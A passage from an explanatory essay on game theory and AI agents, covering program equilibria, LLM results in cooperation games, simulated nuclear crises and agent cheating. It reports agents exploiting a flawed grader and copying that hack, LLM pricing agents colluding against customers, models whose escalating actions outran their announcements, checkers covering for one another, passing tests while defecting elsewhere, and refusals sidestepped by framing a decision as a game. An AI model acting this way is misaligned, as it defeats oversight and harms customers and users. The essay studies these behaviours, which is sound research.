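In Chicken, a player can do worse by predicting well. Suppose Bob's program reads Ann's, works out what it will do and makes the best reply. Ann should then submit a program that always drives on. Bob's program will swerve, which gives him −1. If neither program could read the other, the mixed equilibrium would give each player an expected payoff of −0.1. Bob would be better off with a program that didn't read Ann's code, as long as she knew this. But if both players submit programs that drive on without reading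 the other's code, they crash.

This is the commitment race from the human version of Chicken, but programs could start it much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Clifton cites for the idea, worries that the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought. An agent that keeps thinking may realise that its opponent has already committed, and then it has to give way. Two powerful systems might therefore commit to crude demands before either considers what the other would do.

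One objection is that committing blindly is a bad gamble. With Clifton's payoffs, it beats waiting only if there is less than a one in ten chance that the other side has also committed blindly. An agent that expects a race therefore has a reason not to join it. That reason is weaker when a crash does less harm or winning is worth more, and an agent that has barely thought about its opponent may misjudge the odds.

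Programs can also make conditional commitments. Suppose Ann and Bob both submit a program that swerves if the other program is a copy and drives on otherwise. Both swerve and get 0, and neither can get more than −1 by submitting something else. The bully's one-line program would get −10. But Ann's program deters Bob from driving on only if he expects it before he writes his own. If he has already committed to driving on, Ann's program also drives on and they collide.

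### Making a crash cheaper

Conitzer and Oesterheld have also proposed a way to limit the damage when commitments conflict, called a safe Pareto improvement. The players change the instructions to their programs so that each player ends up at least as well off as before, whatever the programs would have chosen. The players don't need to agree on who should give way or predict who will.

Suppose Ann and Bob can pad their cars so that a crash gives each of them a payoff of −2 instead of −10. If their programs take the padding into account, each drives on half the time in the mixed equilibrium instead of one time in ten. They crash in a quarter of games, and each player's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob tell their programs to choose exactly as they would have without padding. The programs then crash in one game in a hundred, the same rate as without padding,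 and each player's average payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02.

Clifton's agenda includes a related proposal called surrogate goals, meant to deflect threats. A designer makes an agent care about something harmless as much as it cares about what its owner values. A blackmailer could then gain as much by threatening the harmless thing, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

The scheme works only if everyone follows the new instructions. If Bob's program still drives on one time in ten, Ann could secretly exploit the padding by telling hers to always drive on. She would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. So each side needs to check the other's code, and each needs to know that the other didn't write a more aggressive program because it expected the padding. The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Instead of padding the cars, they could agree that Ann goes first whenever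 both programs would drive on. Both would prefer that to a crash, but Bob would rather go first himself, so they would have to bargain again.

### What readable code does to deception

When players can read each other's code, they can't deceive each other about how they make decisions. Kongming's campfires would not have fooled an opponent who could read his plan. The merchant's informant couldn't have hidden a planned betrayal either.

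Programs can still bluff when their code is public, because the code shows how a player responds to private information without revealing that information. Ann could publish her equilibrium poker strategy as a program and earn just as much with it, as long as Bob can't see her card or the random numbers the program uses.

Inspection is also less useful when it is incomplete. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes. They prove that, if both players can always do this, programs reach only outcomes that are already equilibria of the ordinary game (leaving aside random choice between programs). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their example, Bob sees only how Ann's program behaves in certain tests, so she can submit one that cooperates in those tests and defects everywhere else. Tests deter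 her only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

Partial knowledge of the opponent can still be enough for programs to cooperate. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of each program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity a signal removed. The programs cooperated when they were confident enough that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. When they required 80% confidence, every simulated population defected if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty and cooperated fully if it removed 48%. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, and under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold.

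Cooperation isn't always welcome in these models. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AI systems assigned to check each other's work. Two such systems "cooperate" by covering for each other, so people may want them to know less about each other.

It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. Anyone with access to a network can copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody can read them the way one can read DupocBot's code. Probes of a model's hidden states have so far recovered only a few facts about its opponent, and only in small games. Duclaux and colleagues hope that better tools of this kind will narrow the gap between their toy programs and language models. For now, people mostly judge a network by testing it, and the theorem from Duclaux and colleagues shows that a player can evade this kind of inspection.

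### Would an AI keep a promise to humans?

This matters for deals between people and AI systems. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which people let an AI they could still shut down grow into a superintelligence. In return, the AI promises to spend a large share of its resources on a future that people would like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would break the promise.

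They expect such an AI to have no sense of honour. In their view, people keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than careful calculation about reputation. Training is unlikely to produce the same dislike in an AI. Like the rising power in Fearon's commitment problem, the AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it once it was superintelligent.

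Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether the AI could bind itself in advance. Even if it could, people wouldn't be able to tell a real commitment from a false one. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying is worthwhile only if you are more than 80% sure that the car works. If the dealers know you can't tell the difference, they will offer you the broken cars. Two superintelligences that understood each other's minds could make binding deals, much as two copies of DupocBot do, but people couldn't take part.

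Yudkowsky and Soares also object to some proposed remedies. The AI could supply tools for reading its mind, but people would have no way to know whether the tools worked. It could help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to build good ones could also leave itself a way around them. It might even make a sincere promise but be wrong about what it will become, just as a four-year-old can't make binding promises for the adult they will grow into.

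If Anyone Builds It concedes that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. This allows a more modest bargain, in which an AI that people can still control could do its part first and people would do theirs later. The human promise would then have to be credible. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep such promises, and they object to the practice, common in 2024, of offering ChatGPT imaginary money for better answers.

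The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and argue for giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Many small trades would then give each side something to lose by turning on the other, as repetition does for Ann and Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares answer such arguments by saying that repetition stops working once one side no longer needs the other. Their example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

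The claim about honour is harder to assess. The promises that models break in experimental games are mostly cheap talk, so breaking them is weak evidence about whether training could produce an AI that values keeping its word, or whether that value would survive as the AI became more capable. The argument about verification doesn't depend on the answer. Even if some AIs would keep their promises, people would have to identify them before giving up control, and judge a successor that didn't yet exist.

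## How AI agents behave when put in these games

Language models have now played most of the standard games thousands of times, so researchers can compare the theory's predictions with the models' behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination. Their coordination rates, for example, all fell between 62% and 85%. They differed widely in ten cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the diner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

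Successive models from the same developer may behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. Affonso describes a steady decline from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models, but that series switches from mini models to the smaller nano ones, so it overstates the change between generations. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

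The overall rates are also hard to compare because the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them small, played both one another and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the fixed strategies. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more with friendlier opponents, so its overall rate partly reflects how its opponents played. How it reacted to the previous round is a better guide to its own behaviour. The table shows how often three models cooperated.

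| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22%) than after its opponent cooperated (14%), which no standard theory predicts. An opponent could therefore do well by defecting against it.

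### The last round

Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, and the prompt stated that it would last ten rounds. Backward induction therefore predicts defection in every round. GPT-5 Nano came close to always defecting, but that strategy scores poorly against players who reciprocate. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

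Gemini 3 Pro played much like the 32-point strategy. It cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Kreps and Wilson's theory of reputation predicts a similar pattern, because a calculating player has reason to appear to be a habitual cooperator until the game is nearly over.

Neither argument explains why Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, when people usually cooperate in 10 to 20%. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may instead not apply backward induction to these choices.

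Simple concern for the other player doesn't fit Opus's play well either. Suppose Ann counts Bob's payoff as a fraction *w* of her own. If Bob cooperates in the last round, she gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she cooperates only if *w* is at least two thirds. If he defects, she gets 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so a *w* of one quarter is enough. So if Ann cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator, she will also cooperate with a defector. Opus hardly ever cooperated after a defection. In earlier rounds it could have been retaliating to deter further defections, but its play as a whole looks more like copying whatever the other player did.

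### High-stakes stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn the standard games into 1,535 stories about AI risks listed in a public catalogue. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Both states prefer mutual limits to an arms race, but each would most like to press ahead while the other holds back. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

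Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2%, 98% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 47% | 23%, 68% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20%, 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36%, 92% |
| Pure coordination | 80% | 50%, 92% |
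| No conflict | 100% | 96%, 100% |

Payoffs explain some of the differences between games. Models held back more often in Chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both players, than in the prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs don't explain why Grok cooperated in 2% of prisoner's dilemmas and Opus in 98%. In the stag hunt, models often chose the safe option, which in theory is the better choice for a player who doubts that the other will cooperate.

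In the coordination games, models tended to pick whichever option came first. Shuffling the options lowered their performance by about 10 percentage points. Two copies of a program that share such a habit will coordinate without reasoning about each other.

The wording strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, hardly reacted to the numbers, and Grok became more cooperative. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

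The story should matter only if the numbers leave out something a player cares about. A story about weapons or medical care brings in people whom a table for two players omits, and a model may give them some weight. It may also have learned from human writing that responsible officials in such stories show restraint. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a model's play with bare payoffs is a poor guide to what it will do when the same conflict is described as real events.

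### Contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of various arrangements to the prompts of six models. The rate of best outcomes started at 62%. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 percentage points, while a binding contract raised it by only 3.

The mediator helped more than theory predicts. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to follow the mediator's advice has good reason to follow it too, but in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the mediator recommends. The improvement was too large to have come only from the other games, so models must often have followed advice that went against their stated payoffs.

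In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with friendly messages, because models that learned the other driver would swerve often drove on. But a contract that bound both drivers would have made a crash impossible. The models seem to have read it as binding only the other driver, so the contract result is better evidence of how models interpret a description of a contract than of how contracts themselves affect play.

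*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such arrangements into the rules of play. It gave six models four games and told each model to maximise its own points. In a single round without these arrangements, the recent models nearly always defected, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games. Most of Affonso's games had many rounds, which should encourage cooperation, but *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise points may also have contributed to the difference.

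In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The study's contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose both players accept a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

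The mediators choose moves for the players instead of advising them. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both sign up, but defect for a player who signs up alone. This works much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

In the next table, 0 is what players would earn if everyone defected, and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

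| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller records, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection is still an equilibrium under each of them. The proofs therefore don't establish which arrangement would work best. Contracts may have done well because, once a good contract was in force, a model didn't need to predict its partner.

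The results for changing partners conflict with the theory more directly. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners with no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should give them less reason to protect a reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly.

Without repetition, mediators or contracts, selection removed the few cooperative models, whereas with any of these in place it removed models that defected or chose carelessly. One of these was GPT-4o, which sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even when it had identified the better action.

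### Unfamiliar games

A model may play the prisoner's dilemma well because the game appeared in its training data. To rule this out, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards (*GENSTRAT*, 2026). Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games.

The models' results on these games predicted their ranking on ten newly generated ones, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.95 for six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. A general ranking of the models' abilities didn't explain these correlations.

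The researchers could calculate the equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Against equilibrium play, the five strongest models they tested broke even, and the three weakest lost nearly a chip per deal. So the best models can find good replies in games they have never seen. Affonso found that models are much alike in competition, but here the gaps between them widened on harder games. The standard games may be too easy or too familiar to reveal the differences.

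The strongest models still didn't play as equilibrium requires. They rarely randomised, and the best one gave almost the same answer every time. An opponent who met it repeatedly might learn to exploit that, but each match was a single deal, with no memory of earlier ones.

Reasoning about the opponent brought no clear benefit either, but information about the opponent did help. When Shadarevian and colleagues showed models the exact strategy of a programmed opponent, the models won about 0.7 chips more per game. In the games where the researchers could work out the best reply, GPT-5.4 then played essentially perfectly. This agrees with the hide-and-seek experiment, in which GPT-5.4 used an opponent's beliefs well when given them but inferred them badly. The study doesn't show whether skill at cooperating carries over in the same way.

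### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored escalation on a scale up to 1,000.

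Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they rise. The pattern could also come from a habit of escalating sharply in a crisis, which would take Claude's actions beyond its milder announcements without any plan to mislead.

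The models forecast each other's behaviour fairly well while it stayed steady. In crises without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The forecasts failed when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended crises and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

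Game theory predicts the direction of this change. A player near a known end has less to fear from later retaliation, and a player about to lose anyway has little reason to avoid a gamble. But a player using full backward induction would have taken the deadline into account from the first turn, while GPT-5.2 sometimes waited until the last turn. Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the deadline overcame this reluctance, though only OpenAI has the training details that could confirm this.

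Threats seldom worked. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight concession options. One possible reason is that every game ended with a winner. Fearon argued that both sides should prefer a bargain to a war, but he assumed that they could divide the prize, which would not be possible for models that saw victory and defeat as the only outcomes.

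At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more severe one.

These results rest on few games. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. No human players faced the same crises. The roles may also have encouraged aggression. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable, and in one scenario, a rising power was warned that its opportunity might not come again.

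### Cooperation against customers

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. If Ann and Bob own the only two shops in a town, their repeated prisoner's dilemma is about prices, and "cooperating" means keeping them high. The threat of a long price war can sustain this cooperation, which leaves customers paying more. Ann and Bob don't have to talk to each other, because each can see the other's prices.

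Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple programs learning by trial and error came to set collusive prices without being told to. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found the same with language models. Their agents set prices for competing firms and soon charged above competitive levels. The agents' plans mentioned concerns about starting price wars, which fits the theory of repeated games. Quentin Bertrand, Calvano and others later proved that copies of a simple learning program can learn to collude in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

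The folk theorem allows for both high and low prices, so a regulator can't use it to predict how much a given pair of agents will overcharge. Fish and her colleagues found that apparently harmless changes to the agents' instructions could shift prices substantially. A company's agents could therefore collude without the company having asked them to. Anything that helps agents cooperate, such as the mediators and contracts in CoopEval, could also help them collude.

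### A cheat that spreads

In larger groups, agents also learn from one another. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind told 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work together on 71 unproved mathematical statements and forbade cheating. The agents could send messages and study a shared library of every solution that an automatic grader had passed. After about an hour, they had legitimately solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes other agents had picked it up from the library and the group had used it on all the remaining problems.

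In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, boycotted it or complained. Honest agents may have had a selfish reason to object, because the cheats were using up problems that the honest agents could have solved. Otherwise, we might expect purely selfish agents to leave reporting to others, since it takes effort and benefits everyone.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, looked for the causes of the spread in 17 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

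Payoffs explain some of the cheating. When Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that worked in teams and did not get the sentence, 4 of 68 did. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An accepted cheat is evidence of what the checker lets through, so an agent that wants its code accepted should learn from it. But in game-theoretic terms the agents were hardly playing a game with each other, because one agent's acceptance never depended on what the others did, and a teammate's cheat changed an agent's information without changing its payoffs.

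Cheats also spread without being accepted, so acceptance can't be the whole explanation. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, no work was marked as accepted, and one planted agent cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The agents may have been imitating their teammates or using the only method they had seen pass the test.

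Training also seems to matter. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials and never cheated. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted. This may help explain why complaints among DeepMind's agents failed to stop cheating from spreading, since every cheat in their library had already passed the grader. Vaid adds that those agents had no tools for stopping the spread.

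The habit of cheating didn't always last. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. But when the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

### From stated payoffs to deployed agents

Game theory has done better at predicting how agents respond to a change in the rules than at predicting what a given agent will do. Agents in CoopEval cooperated much more when the rules made cooperation in their interest, and Gemini stopped cooperating when the game had a known last round. The theory gave no reason to expect that one model would cooperate 2% of the time and another, with the same payoffs, 98%, or that agents would copy a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Forecasting those things requires knowing how developers trained the model and what it has just seen.

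To apply even the successful predictions to deployed agents, we need to know what the agents are trying to achieve. A company that asks an agent to negotiate a contract or repair some code doesn't usually give it a payoff table. The agent has to work out what counts as success from its instructions and from what the system accepts. Vaid's experiments come closest to this situation, and in them a single sentence about acceptance was enough to make many rule-following agents cheat.

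Calling a decision a game can change how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on nuclear decisions. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine made a choice when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Payne's crises may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real official. They may also understate the danger from a user who presents a real decision as an exercise.

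Models might also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this recognition and found them in only about 0.3% of samples. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Even a realistic test goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. A firm that tested GPT-4o Mini as a purchasing agent and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have ended up with a far less cooperative agent. Affonso notes that current methods of approving agents for deployment don't track such changes.
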